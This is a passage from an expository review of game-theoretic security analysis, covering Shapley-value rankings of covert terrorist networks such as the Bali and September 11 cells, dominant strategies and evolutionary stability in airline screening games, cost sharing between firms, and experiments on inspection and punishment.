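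Their proof uses the Shapley values of strangers, people with no contacts in the network. Suppose a stranger, D, is added to the chain A–B–C. D disconnects any connected group of two or more that D joins, so D's Shapley value is a weighted count of those groups. If there are *x* connected pairs and *y* connected triples, D's value is −(*x*/12 + *y*/4), which here is −5/12. With a second stranger in the network, D's value is −(*x*/30 + *y*/20), which is −7/60. Solving the two equations gives the correct counts, *x* = 2 and *y* = 1. In a larger network, adding more strangers gives enough equations to count the connected groups of every size. Michalak and colleagues show separately that this counting problem is #P-complete, so computing the Shapley value must be at least as hard.

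Real networks are small and sparse enough to benefit from an algorithm that visits only the connected groups. For each group, the algorithm finds the members whose removal would disconnect it and the outsiders with no link to anyone in it, which is enough to compute every member's Shapley value correctly. Krebs's wider September 11 network, which includes accomplices, has 36 members and 125 links. Only 402 million of its 69 billion possible groups (0.59%) are connected. The algorithm took 38 minutes on 16 processor cores, while a general method would have needed weeks.

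Michalak and colleagues also developed a sampling method that draws random groups instead of random orders, so each draw gives information about every member. After running for four seconds on the same network, its largest error was 0.029% of the network's total value, compared with over 0.2% for ordinary sampling.

Later work has removed most of the remaining difficulty in computing the ranking. *A new approximation method for the Shapley value* (van Campen, Hamers and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method that cuts the average sampling error by almost 30%, and applies it to a version of the September 11 network with 69 members. *Efficiently Computing the Shapley Value of Connectivity Games in Low-Treewidth Graphs* (van der Zanden and Bodlaender, 2022) presents an algorithm that quickly finds exact values for several covert networks that earlier researchers could only approximate. The algorithm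 works well when a network has low treewidth, which roughly means that it branches like a tree and has few loops. An agency can now compute the ranking from a drawing of the network and a characteristic function, but it is harder to establish that the drawing and the function are right.

### Choosing two people instead of one

An agency that acts against the two people with the highest scores can waste effort if they do the same job. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a city that wants to build two hospitals so that every district can reach one quickly. The two districts with the best closeness scores are next to each other, so building in both leaves other districts too far away.

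Flores and colleagues deal with this by scoring the pair directly. Their Shapley group value treats the members of a group as a single player and computes that player's Shapley value in the smaller game. In the Bali network, Samudra and Muklas are the best pair, with 0.453, followed by Samudra and Azahari with 0.392. Samudra and Feri get 0.350, which is less than Samudra gets alone and only fifteenth among pairs, although Feri ranks third as an individual. Samudra already has all of Feri's contacts.

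They also give an example with nine people. Two organisers have three contacts each, and a courier knows both organisers. Each organiser has a Shapley value of 0.386, the courier 0.361 and each contact −0.022. The two organisers do not know each other, so as a pair they can connect those who have already joined only if the courier is among them. The courier joins before the pair in half of the orders, so the pair's group value is 0.5. An organiser and the courier, who know each other, have a group value of 0.668.

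Flores and colleagues suggest that police could use the group value to choose whom to arrest, or whom to feed false information so that it spreads. Their own example casts doubt on this. If the police arrest one organiser and the courier, the other organiser and three contacts can carry on as a group of four. If they arrest both organisers, the remaining seven people have no contact with one another. The two organisers are also the better pair to misinform, because together they know everyone else.

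In the six-person network too, the best pair to arrest is not the top two individuals, and ranking pairs by group value doesn't identify it either. Members 4 and 5 have a group value of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for 4 and 1. But arresting 4 and 5 leaves three people who all know one another, while arresting 4 and 1 leaves no group larger than two.

The group value averages what a pair would add to each group it might join, whereas arresting the pair removes it from the full network. A sensor's Shapley value differs from the loss caused by removing the sensor for the same reason. An agency planning arrests should calculate what would remain of the network without each possible pair, which takes only 630 checks for a network of 36 people.

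### The ranking depends on the function

*Ranking Terrorists in Networks* (Husslage, Borm and colleagues, 2014) changes the game used in the 2013 study. The value of a connected group is the sum of its members' weights multiplied by the weight of its strongest link. A disconnected group now has the value of its highest-valued connected part, so adding a member can no longer reduce a group's value, and no one gets a negative score.

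This corrects the problem with member 6, but frequent contact now makes a group more valuable because it shows that the members work closely together. In the Bali study, frequent contact made a group less valuable because it increased the risk of discovery. Suppose that in the chain A–B–C, the link between A and B has a weight of 1, the link between B and C has a weight of 5, and each person has a weight of 1.

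| Member | Bali function (2013) | New function (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 2 |
| B | 0.31 | 7 |
| C | −0.19 | 6 |

B ranks first in both columns, but A and C change places. Both ideas about frequent contact are reasonable, and the Shapley value doesn't help an analyst choose between them. The Bali function may also partly explain why a suicide bomber ranked so high, if he had little contact with the others.

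The new function ranked Atta first among the nineteen hijackers, followed by Ziad Jarrah and Marwan Al-Shehhi. Al-Omari fell to seventh. This looks closer to the accepted account of the attack, but the analysts had used the official report on the attacks to assign the personal weights. They gave Atta and Jarrah the highest weight, 4, Al-Shehhi a 3, and fourteen of the others a 1. The ranking therefore partly reflects what the analysts already believed.

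*It's Not Whom You Know* (Istrate, Bonchiş and Gatina, 2019) instead bases a group's value on its members' skills. In its example from the same attack, a group can carry out a hijacking if it has at least two fighters and one pilot, whether or not they know one another. If the nineteen hijackers consisted of four pilots and fifteen fighters, each pilot would have a Shapley value of 0.154 and each fighter 0.026. Flores and colleagues, using the 2013 function, ranked the four cell leaders, who were also the pilots, only 48th among groups of four.

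Analyses of the Bali cell disagree about whether it had a leader. *Leaderless Covert Networks* (Husslage, Lindelauf and Hamers, 2012) found that members have similar scores in covert networks that balance secrecy and efficiency well, and that the Bali network followed this leaderless principle. A year later, the method gave Samudra by far the highest score. The difference probably comes from the weights, since the 2012 paper also found that scores become much less equal when some members communicate far more often than others.

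### Missing links and missing people

Husslage and colleagues tested how much the new ranking depends on the data. In 1,000 simulations, they added or deleted up to 4 links in the hijackers' network, which has 33. The top five stayed the same in half of the simulations and lost one member in another quarter. Changing the weights of four randomly chosen people usually replaced one of the top five.

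Changing the weight of a single link from 1 to 4 distorted the ranking more. In one case, it moved the two lowest-ranked hijackers, Satam Suqami and Wail Alshehri, into the top five. The function multiplies a group's value by the weight of its strongest link, so every connected group that included both men became four times as valuable. An analyst who overrates one intercepted phone call could distort a ranking in the same way.

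The authors conclude that the ranking is robust to small changes in the data. That is fair for four links, but a covert network may have many more hidden links, and hidden people as well. Flores and colleagues kept the 2013 function and added the people who had supported the hijackers, with a weight of zero. Al-Omari fell from first to below sixth, because the hijackers who had depended on him now had other connections. Nawaf Alhazmi, who had not been in the top six, came first. By the standard of the fuller network, an agency that had found only the nineteen hijackers would have watched the wrong man most closely.

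### After an arrest

The Shapley value describes the network as it was when the analyst drew it. Suppose the police arrest member 4, the highest scorer in the six-person network. Members 1, 2 and 3 lose touch with 5 and 6. If member 1 then contacts member 5, that link reconnects the five remaining members, and member 1's value rises from 0.083 to 0.567. The analyst could not have predicted this from the original ranking, which gave 1, 2 and 3 the same score.

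Covert networks may also be built to survive the capture of highly connected members. *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* compares the Bali cell with a heroin distribution network in New York and concludes that their structures withstand such captures well. Surveillance has an advantage over arrest because members have no reason to change the network if they do not notice they are being watched. The Shapley ranking is probably a better guide to whom to watch than to whom to arrest, provided that the analyst recalculates it as new contacts appear.

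The case of Jemaah Islamiyah does not settle whether removing key people works, because Indonesian authorities arrested too many members to test the effect of choosing a few people well. They arrested about 876 between October 2002 and October 2021, according to *Jemaah Islamiyah 20 Years After the Bali Bombings*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Casualties fell from over 500 in the 2002 attacks to about 60 in the hotel bombings of 2009. But the group also changed its form, adding a political wing to its social and military ones, according to RSIS's *Jemaah Islamiyah After the 2002 Bali Bombings*. Its leaders announced its dissolution in June 2024, though the Counter Extremism Project reports that some elements remain active.

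In the 36-member version of the September 11 network, Michalak and colleagues ranked Zacarias Moussaoui first, ahead of Al-Omari and Atta. US authorities had arrested Moussaoui in August 2001, and the attack went ahead without him. One case cannot refute the method, but it shows that the member with the top score is not necessarily indispensable.

A study of the Hofstad network, a group of 67 Dutch radicals, gives more support to network analysis in general. *Terroristische netwerken en intelligence* (2009) ("Terrorist networks and intelligence") found that the network's most central member was Mohammed B., whom the secret service had considered marginal and who murdered the film-maker Theo van Gogh in 2004. The study used ordinary measures of network position, not the Shapley value, and called for more research to validate its results. A fair test of the Shapley value would choose the function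 and the data before an attack or a wave of arrests, then compare the Shapley ranking with a simple measure such as betweenness. The Bali and September 11 studies could not do this because they began after the attacks.

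## Choosing among the three concepts, and where their answers agree

Dominance and evolutionary stability are both properties of strategies, so whether a strategy has one sometimes determines whether it has the other. Neither property determines the Shapley value, which divides a total among the players.

### What each answer implies about the others

If a symmetric game has a strictly dominant strategy s, then (s, s) is its only Nash equilibrium and s is its only ESS. The equilibrium is unique because s is the only best response to anything the opponent does. Every ESS forms a symmetric Nash equilibrium when both players use it, so no other strategy can be an ESS. s is an ESS because E(s, s) > E(t, s) for every other strategy t, and the stability condition applies only when these payoffs are equal.

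A weakly dominant strategy s is the only possible ESS. If some other strategy x were an ESS, s would have to tie with x against x, and x would then have to do better than s against s, which weak dominance rules out. But s is not always an ESS. It is one exactly when every other pure strategy t does strictly worse than s against at least one of s and t.

In general, an ESS must resist newcomers who play mixed strategies as well as those who play pure ones. *Optimization-Based Algorithm for Evolutionarily Stable Strategies against Pure Mutations* (2018) treats resistance to pure newcomers alone as a weaker requirement. For a weakly dominant strategy s, the two requirements are equivalent, because no pure strategy in a mixture ever does better than s.

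With only two strategies, s and t are the only possible opponents, so weak dominance guarantees the strict inequality. With three, s may be strictly better only against the third. Suppose screening costs an airline 95 and its machines can also inspect transferred bags for nothing. With the usual numbers (a direct risk of 0.1, a risk of 0.2 from an unprotected partner and a loss of 1000), its costs are:

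| | Partner screens all bags | Partner screens only its own | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screen all bags** | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| **Screen only its own** | 95 | 95 | 295 |
| **Refuse** | 100 | 100 | 280 |

Screening all bags is weakly dominant, but it is not an ESS. As long as nobody refuses, airlines that skip the transferred bags do just as well, and their share can drift upwards. Sandholm calls such a strategy neutrally stable, meaning newcomers cannot do better than the incumbents but may do equally well. While every airline that screens inspects all bags, an airline never gains by refusing, however many others refuse. But once drift has ended the inspection of transferred bags everywhere, refusing spreads to all airlines if more than 25% try it.

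When attackers and defenders form separate populations, a weakly dominant strategy may not be an ESS, even if each side has only two actions. Collins and colleagues give a version of the alarm game in which alarms cost the defender nothing, so raising the alarm is weakly dominant. But if there are no attacks, silent defenders do equally well. The equilibrium with alarms and no attacks is therefore not strict, and by Selten's theorem it is not an ESS. Attacks die out once more than 5/6 of defenders use the alarm, and after that defenders have no incentive to adopt it or keep using it.

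An ESS need not be even weakly dominant. In the original airline game at a cost of 95, protecting and refusing are both evolutionarily stable, and neither dominates the other.

### When evolution does not find the dominant strategy

The proof that a strictly dominant strategy is evolutionarily stable assumes a large population, in which incumbents and newcomers face the same mix of partners. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) gives a game with a strictly dominant strategy in which only the dominated strategy is stable if the two players are the whole population. The paper uses a test that Schaffer introduced in 1988, under which a strategy is stable if whoever uses it does at least as well as an opponent who uses something else.

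The same happens in the airline game. At a cost of 70, protecting is strictly dominant, but an airline that protects while the other refuses loses 270, and the refuser loses only 100. If each airline copies whichever did better, both end up refusing and lose 280 each. This would happen even if protection were free, because the protector would still lose 200 and the refuser 100. Protection helps the other airline more than the one that pays for it, so when there are only two, an airline can do better than its rival by refusing.

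The effect fades as the population grows. Among six airlines paired at random, a lone refuser still pays less than the average protector (100 against 110). Among eight, the average protector pays less, but by under 2. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, apply Schaffer's concept to small groups such as neighbouring countries. They find that evolution favours players who reject some peaceful divisions of resources that players in a Nash equilibrium would accept.

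Whether strictly dominated strategies disappear also depends on how players learn. Replicator dynamics drive them out, but Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that many other plausible learning rules do not always do so. Their result covers every rule under which behaviour changes continuously, growth tends to go with higher payoffs, the population rests only at Nash equilibria, and an unused strategy appears if it is the best reply. For each such rule, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives.

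One of their constructions starts from rock-paper-scissors with losses larger than wins, so that the population never settles, and adds a copy of scissors that always earns slightly less than scissors. When scissors pays well, so does the copy, and players who compare the copy only with their current strategy keep switching to it. Under two common families of rules, the share of players using the copy keeps returning to above one sixth indefinitely. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) argues that rules based on imitation can have the same effect.

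None of this can happen if behaviour settles down, because it can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody uses a strictly dominated strategy. So the prediction that firms will abandon a dominated security practice is more reliable where threats are steady than where attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Hofbauer and Sandholm add that players in a large, complicated game may not recognise that a strategy is dominated.

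### Two firms, three answers

Now suppose two airlines have different costs. Protection costs firm 1 120 and firm 2 150, and the risks are as before. Their average costs, with firm 1's first, are:

| | Firm 2 protects | Firm 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 protects** | 120, 150 | 320, 100 |
| **Firm 1 refuses** | 100, 350 | 280, 280 |

Refusing saves firm 1 either 20 or 40, and firm 2 either 50 or 70. It is strictly dominant for both, so both refuse and each loses 280.

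Because the firms' costs differ, the game is not symmetric, and an evolutionary analysis needs one population of firms like firm 1 and another of firms like firm 2. Both firms refusing is a strict equilibrium and therefore an ESS. Refusing also spreads from any starting shares, because it is the better choice against every mixture of partners. The evolutionary analysis adds only an explanation of how firms with no knowledge of the game would reach the same result.

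The Shapley value is calculated from the cost to each group of firms. A firm alone loses 280. Together the firms can both protect for 270, which is cheaper than protecting only firm 1 (420 in all), only firm 2 (450) or neither (560). The first firm to join therefore adds 280 to the total cost, and the second reduces it by 10. Each firm should bear the average of these two changes, which is 135. Firm 1 spends 120 on its own protection and pays 15 to firm 2, which spends 150 on its own.

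Both firms would have reason to sign even without the payment, since firm 1 would gain 160 and firm 2 would gain 130. With it, each gains 145. The core would allow any split from firm 1 receiving a net 10 to firm 1 bearing a cost of 280. But if firm 2's protection cost were 400, the cheapest plan would be for firm 1 alone to protect, and firm 1 would refuse without payment because its cost would rise from 280 to 320. Each firm's Shapley share would then be 210, so firm 2 would pay 110 to firm 1.

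The Shapley calculation starts from what each firm can get alone. For firm 1, that depends on what firm 2 does, but if refusing is strictly dominant for both firms, there is only one sensible value to use. The next table shows what happens at lower costs. An outcome counts as stable if it is an ESS between the two populations.

| Cost of protecting (firm 1, firm 2) | Dominant strategy | Stable outcomes | Cost to each alone | Shapley shares | Firm 1 pays firm 2 |
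|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 75 | protect | both protect | 60, 75 | 60, 75 | nothing |
| 85, 95 | none | both protect | 85, 95 | 85, 95 | nothing |
| | | both refuse | 280, 280 | 90, 90 | 5 |
| 120, 150 | refuse | both refuse | 280, 280 | 135, 135 | 15 |

At 60 and 75 all three concepts agree: self-interest already leads the two firms to the plan that is best for the pair, and the Shapley value requires no payment between them. At 85 and 95 dominance gives no answer, and the other two concepts give no single answer. There are two stable outcomes, and the Shapley shares depend on which one the analyst takes as the result of not cooperating. The firms would have to agree on that outcome before they could agree on the payment.

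The bottom row also shows that the Shapley value does not follow from the other two concepts, nor do they follow from it. It divides the cost of both firms protecting, an outcome that neither dominance nor evolution would bring about. Under the Shapley value, two identical firms split their bill equally at costs of 70, 95 and 120, but protecting is dominant at 70, refusing is dominant at 120, and neither is dominant at 95.

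### Making the agreement hold

Signing the deal does not change the table of costs, so refusing to protect remains dominant. If firm 1 owes the 15 only when both have protected, a firm that breaks the agreement while the other keeps it pays 100 instead of 135. Each firm can therefore save 35 by breaking the agreement alone, but each would lose 145 if both broke it.

Suppose each firm deposits a bond with their trade association, which keeps the bond of any firm that does not protect. A bond of just over 35 makes keeping the agreement an equilibrium. Firm 2 would still do better to break the agreement if it expected firm 1 to break it, and keeping the agreement is dominant for both firms only if the bond exceeds 70.

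Firms that deal with each other every year may not need a bond. If each protects only as long as the other always has, breaking the agreement gains a firm 35 once but costs it 145 in every later year. Keeping the agreement is therefore worthwhile if the relationship has at least about a 20% chance of continuing each year. This works only if each firm can see whether the other screens its bags. Kunreuther and Heal observe that security investments normally have no visible benefits until a disaster occurs, which makes it hard for social pressure to enforce them.

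### Which question to ask

The concept should follow from the question and from the information at hand.

| | Dominant strategy | ESS | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Is one action best for this player whatever the others do? | Which behaviour will last once most of a population has adopted it? | How should a group divide what it achieves or pays together? |
| **Information required** | The player's own payoffs against everything the others could do | The payoffs of all players, and how strategies spread | The worth of every group that could form |
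| **Output** | One action, or no answer | One strategy or mixture, several, or none | One number for each player |
| **Typical error** | Assuming that what is best for each player is best for all, or that it stays best when an opponent can watch and react | Reading a forecast as advice, or applying it where nobody imitates anybody | Reading a share as the loss from removing that player, or as proof that the player will stay |

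A defender should probably check for dominance first, because it takes the least information and, in a large population, a strictly dominant strategy is also the only evolutionarily stable one. If no strategy is dominant, deleting any dominated actions still makes the game smaller. The Shapley value applies only after the defenders have decided to act together, and it requires working out what each group of them could achieve without the rest.

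The most common problem in security is how one defender should act against one attacker who adapts, and the table does not cover it. Usually neither side has a dominant strategy, there is no population in which a strategy could be evolutionarily stable, and there is no coalition whose payoff the Shapley value could divide. The suitable concept is a Nash or Stackelberg equilibrium.

### What the 80 papers use

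In the review of 80 papers by Collins and colleagues, 79% of the models use the Nash equilibrium or a variant of it, such as the Stackelberg equilibrium, and 76% have only two players. Five models are evolutionary and three are coalitional, meaning that players form groups. The study of cloud storage by Ahmed Abass and co-authors, which uses a FlipIt model, also looks for an ESS. In the coalitional models, the usual question is which group will hold together, not how it should divide its gains.

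Dominant strategies are used mostly to find an equilibrium, as in some studies of intrusion detection and of honeypots, which are fake systems set up to lure intruders. A 2003 paper by Alpcan and Başar used the Shapley value to rank sensors.

These counts partly reflect how the review chose its papers. Its search used six phrases on topics such as intrusion detection, hidden long-term intrusions and information sharing. None concerned insurance or cost sharing, where coalitional models are more natural, and physical patrols were outside the review's scope. The share of Nash models would probably be lower in a wider sample, though a share below half seems very unlikely.

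### How much a defender has to know

Collins and colleagues argue that most of these models require knowledge that a real defender rarely has. Someone who computes an equilibrium in advance and then plays it must know who the players are, what each can do, and how each values every outcome. They doubt all three:

- One attacker can control many internet addresses, so a defender under constant attack may not know whether there is one opponent or several.
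- A defender can hardly list the methods of an intruder who succeeds by staying hidden.
- A defender can measure what a false alarm costs, but it is much harder to measure what a breach is worth to the intruder.

All eight types of model in the review require the modeller to specify the players and their actions, and all but one usually require exact payoffs. The exception is Bayesian games, in which players hold beliefs about one another and can revise them, but even these typically allow the attacker only two possible sets of payoffs. The review also found that no paper stated everything its players were assumed to know.

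Collins and colleagues want models that start from a range of possible attackers, abilities and payoffs and let the defender learn which are real. They also suggest taking numbers from existing standards. Some work on systems that keep changing their configuration already takes them from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, in which experts rate how severe a software flaw is and how easily an attacker can exploit it.

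Of the three concepts, dominance comes closest to avoiding the objection, since it needs only the player's own payoffs, and often only rough figures for those. If protection costs 120 and the loss would be 1000, refusing protection is dominant when the direct risk is below 12%, whatever the risk from partners. A dominant strategy also doesn't depend on the opponent being rational, which Collins and colleagues list as another weak point of the Nash equilibrium.

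The defender still needs a complete list of what the attacker could do. In the free-alarm game, an intruder who can send decoys to waste the investigators' time adds a column to the payoff table. Silence may be better in that column, and if it is, the dominance disappears. Adding an overlooked attack can remove dominance but never create it, so a finding that nothing is dominant is more reliable than a finding that something is.

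A more serious limitation is that dominance often gives no answer. Collins and colleagues point out that the alarm stops being dominant as soon as it costs anything, because silence is then better when nobody attacks. They conclude that dominance can justify defences that are free or cost very little. However, always raising the alarm remains good advice when the cost is small. If each alarm costs 0.05 and a missed attack still costs 5, a defender who follows this policy does at most 0.05 worse than the best possible choice, whatever the attacker does. That guarantee is nearly as useful as dominance, and it requires no guess about the attacker's preferences. If each alarm costs 1, as in the original game, the same policy can do 1 worse than silence, and the defender again has to estimate what the attacker wants.

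The objection also applies to an ESS, because the analyst needs everyone's payoffs and a model of how firms learn, which is more than a Nash equilibrium requires. The objection is weaker for information sharing, where the players are known firms rather than hidden intruders. Collins and colleagues accept that the players and their choices are known in that case, but not that anyone knows what shared information is worth.

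Whether the Shapley value requires guessing the attacker's preferences depends on where the group figures come from. Three sites that share a perimeter can get theirs from contractors' quotes, which don't depend on those preferences. In the example of the guards at sites X and Y, the worth of each group depended on which site the attacker would choose, so the defender still had to guess.

Even defenders can gain by misreporting their costs to each other. In the two-firm deal, firm 2 could claim that protection costs it 170 instead of 150. The joint bill would then appear to be 290, each share would be 145, and firm 1 would pay firm 2 25 instead of 15. Firm 2's net cost would fall from 135 to 125 at firm 1's expense. Firm 1 can exaggerate in the same way. Every 2 that either firm adds to its reported cost shifts 1 to the other, so the firms should divide audited invoices rather than estimates.

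## Checking the predictions against what people do

A dominance prediction fails if people who understand their payoffs choose a dominated action. A prediction about stable behaviour fails if attack and defence rates settle at other levels, or respond to payoffs other than the predicted ones. The Shapley value is a recommended division, so behaviour can't refute it, but experimenters can check whether groups arrive at it when they bargain. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratories, where the experimenter sets the payoffs. In the field, a failed prediction may only mean that the analyst guessed wrong about what a breach is worth to the intruder.

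### When refusing to protect is dominant

In *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games*, Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009) had 520 people, mostly students, play the airline game in its prisoner's dilemma form. Each player kept the same partner for ten rounds and then drew a new one. Protecting cost 12. In the version with certain losses, each player also lost 10 if exactly one of them refused to protect, and 16 if both refused. Refusing therefore cost 10 instead of 12 when the partner protected, and 16 instead of 22 when the partner refused, so it was strictly dominant in any single round. In the other versions, losses were random, and the experimenters set the size of the losses to keep average costs roughly the same.

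| Version | Choices to protect |
|---|---|
| Certain losses | 57% |
| Random losses, probability 0.6 | 41% |
| Random losses, probability 0.4 | 31% |
| Random losses, probability 0.2 | 26% |

If everyone had used the dominant strategy of the single round, all four figures would be zero. But the 57% is weaker evidence against dominance than it looks, because refusing every time is not dominant over ten rounds. Suppose the partner protects in the first round and then copies the player's previous choice. Always refusing costs 10 + 9 × 16 = 154, while protecting nine times and refusing in the last round costs 118. Players with certain losses seem to have understood this. By their eighth partner, their rate of protection fell slowly for eight rounds and then sharply in the last two, when they had little left to gain from the partner's goodwill.

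Random losses brought behaviour closer to the dominance prediction, apparently because players responded to their luck as well as to their partner. Kunreuther and colleagues found that a player who had refused to protect while the partner protected was less likely to protect in return if no loss had followed. Airlines that copy whoever had a good year also mistake luck for a good decision. Real breaches are much rarer than the experiment's one round in five, so the effect may well be stronger outside the laboratory. The stakes were modest, though, since the experimenters paid game earnings to only one randomly chosen pair per session.

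When protecting and refusing are both equilibria, as they are in the airline game at a cost of 95, dominance does not predict which one players will choose. Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, found that groups in this position often failed to coordinate on protection when everyone chose at once, but did better when players could move one after another. That makes sense in the airline game at that cost, because a second airline that sees the first protect saves 5 by protecting too, and the first can expect it to do so.

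Groups also protected more often when each player could prevent the largest single threat on their own. The airline example shows why, since an airline needs to be 75% confident that its partner will protect when the risk from an unprotected partner is 0.2, but only 50% confident when that risk is 0.1.

Shafran's *Interdependent security experiments* also found that subjects rarely reached the equilibrium in which everyone pays for protection. In the pilot study *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang used a game in which the least protected member determines everyone's security. Players kept experimenting with their choices and rarely settled down. A pilot study is weak evidence, but equilibrium analysis is of little use for describing players who are still experimenting.

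No field study seems to have compared firms' decisions with their dominance thresholds. To do so, a researcher would need each firm's cost of protection and direct risk, which Kearns and Ortiz had to assume.

### Recognising a dominant bid

In the wireless network, honesty was dominant because the owner with the lowest report was paid the second-lowest report. This rule is a second-price auction in reverse. In an ordinary second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is dominant. People are surprisingly bad at these auctions. In experiments published in 1993, John Kagel and Dan Levin found that most bids were above the bidder's value.

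Shengwu Li offered an explanation in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017). A strategy is obviously dominant if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative, judged from the point where the two first diverge. Ann's honest report of 2 fails this test because it could leave her with nothing, if somebody else reports 1, while a report of 4 could gain her 5, if the others report 7 or more. To see that honesty is still better, she has to compare the two reports case by case, holding the others' reports fixed.

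The network could instead start by offering 10 and lower the offer until only one owner is left. Carol drops out at 7 and Bob at 5, so Ann again gets the job for 5. Now her choice is obvious. While the offer is above 2, dropping out gives her nothing and staying in can't leave her worse off. Once it falls below 2, staying in can only lose her money.

Li's subjects chose the dominant strategy significantly more often in mechanisms of this kind than in equivalent ones without the property. A security designer should therefore be wary of relying on a proof that honesty is dominant if the participants are people. The falling offer needs several rounds of messages, which drain batteries, and it has no benefit if software submits the reports.

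### Does a harsher penalty reduce attacks?

If a caught attacker in the alarm game loses 5 instead of 1, the Nash equilibrium has fewer alarms (1/2 instead of 5/6) but just as many attacks. Few people outside game theory would expect this, so it is a good test.

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experimental design for testing the predictions. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports results from 196 subjects who made 5,880 decisions. Half of the subjects earned money in a quiz and could then steal it from each other, gaining 5 per theft. The other half could pay 5 to inspect one potential thief and received 10 for catching a theft. The fine for a caught thief was 6 for 15 rounds and 25 for the other 15.

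With a fine of 6, a thief who escaped gained 5 and one who was caught lost 1. These are the attacker's payoffs in the alarm game, so the equilibrium inspection rate is also 5/6. The inspectors' payoffs differed from the defender's, so the equilibrium theft rate is 5/10 instead of the alarm game's 1/5. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds.

| | Theft, equilibrium | Theft, observed | Inspection, equilibrium | Inspection, observed |
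|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine of 6, played first** | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| **Fine of 25, played second** | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| **Fine of 25, played first** | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| **Fine of 6, played second** | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Inspection fell when the fine rose, but much less than predicted, and theft also fell, contrary to the prediction. The payoffs help explain the change in theft. When the fine was 6 and came first, inspectors checked about half the time, so a theft earned about 2 on average and people stole more than half the time. When the fine rose to 25, inspectors checked a little over a third of the time, so a theft lost about 4 on average. People stole less, though a purely self-interested player would have stopped.

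Rauhut and Junker explain this by limited rationality. They simulated players whose decisions were part calculation and part chance, and a roughly equal mix matched the observed rates. They chose that mix after seeing the data, so the match only modestly supports their explanation.

Another explanation doesn't require thieves to make mistakes. If inspectors enjoy seeing a thief pay a heavy fine, a catch is worth more to them when the fine is 25, so they become indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting at a lower theft rate. That would explain the drop in theft, but not an inspection rate so far above 20%.

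Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, ran the opposite test with 200 subjects by raising the inspectors' reward. In equilibrium, this should reduce theft and leave inspection unchanged. Theft fell, but inspection rose. Both experiments suggest that people react to the other side's payoffs, as the equilibrium predicts, but also to their own, contrary to the equilibrium prediction.

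The clearest evidence comes from a game closer to a patrol. Holt and Palfrey (2022), in *Bilateral Conflict*, had 96 students play in fixed pairs of attacker and defender. The attacker chose between two methods, and the defender chose a defence that suited one of them. Each pair played 20 rounds before and 20 rounds after a change in how much the first method earned. In one version, the first method earned 2 against the right defence and 8 against the wrong one, then 6 and 12. In the other, the figures were 3 and 6, then 6 and 12. (Half of the sessions used the reverse order.)

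| Improvement in the first method | Its share of attacks in equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both payoffs rise by 4 | 33% → 33% | 33% → 59% |
| Both payoffs double | 50% → 33% | 49% → 63% |

In equilibrium, the defender guards against the improved method more often, which makes it no more attractive than the other one. Real defenders also guarded against it more often, but not often enough. When the first method was stronger, they used the defence against the second method 19% of the time, instead of the equilibrium rate of 11%. Attackers then earned about 7.1 on average from the first method and about 6.4 from the second, so they had a reason to prefer the first.

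Holt and Palfrey explain the results with quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes but make costly ones less often. In its usual form, a player chooses an action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λΔ)),

where Δ is how much more the action earns than the alternative and λ measures the player's precision. At λ = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as λ grows the result approaches the Nash equilibrium. Their estimate for the whole experiment is λ = 0.7. With a difference of 0.7 in payoffs, the formula gives about 62%, close to the observed 59%.

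The alarm game gives quite different advice under this rule. With λ borrowed from Holt and Palfrey, purely for illustration, the rates are:

| | Caught attacker loses 1 | Caught attacker loses 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash: alarm rate** | 83% | 50% |
| **Nash: attack rate** | 20% | 20% |
| **Quantal response: alarm rate** | 78% | 61% |
| **Quantal response: attack rate** | 56% | 32% |

The levels are not a forecast, since real intruders may be much more precise than students playing for ten-cent units. But at any finite precision, a harsher penalty lowers the attack rate in this game. Punishment reduces only alarms in the extreme case of perfect precision, and the experiments suggest that people are some way from it. A defender who relies on heavier penalties should still expect to lose some of the benefit as the people watching the alarms become less vigilant.

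Enforcers don't always monitor less when penalties are higher, however. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 subjects into groups of three. One player could take money meant for the German Red Cross, and another chose the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%, paying more for a higher probability. The potential thief saw the penalty but not the detection probability. Enforcers monitored more at higher penalties when a person had chosen the penalty, but not when a computer had drawn it at random.

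The game had a single round and enforcers earned nothing from a catch, so the cheapest monitoring was dominant for anyone who cared only about money. In one version, some players set the penalty, and the cheapest penalty was dominant for them under the same assumption. Of those 77 players, 46 chose the cheapest penalty and 31 paid for a heavier one. A strategy that is dominant when payoffs are measured only in money may not be dominant for a player who also wants to protect a charity or punish a thief.

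Potential thieves did not anticipate any of this. Their average estimate of the detection probability differed by only about three percentage points between the lightest and heaviest penalties when a person had set the penalty. About a third of them expected more monitoring at higher penalties, and another third expected less. Attackers who can't see the monitoring apparently don't infer it from the penalty, so a defender who wants monitoring to deter them should make it visible.

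### Looking for cycles

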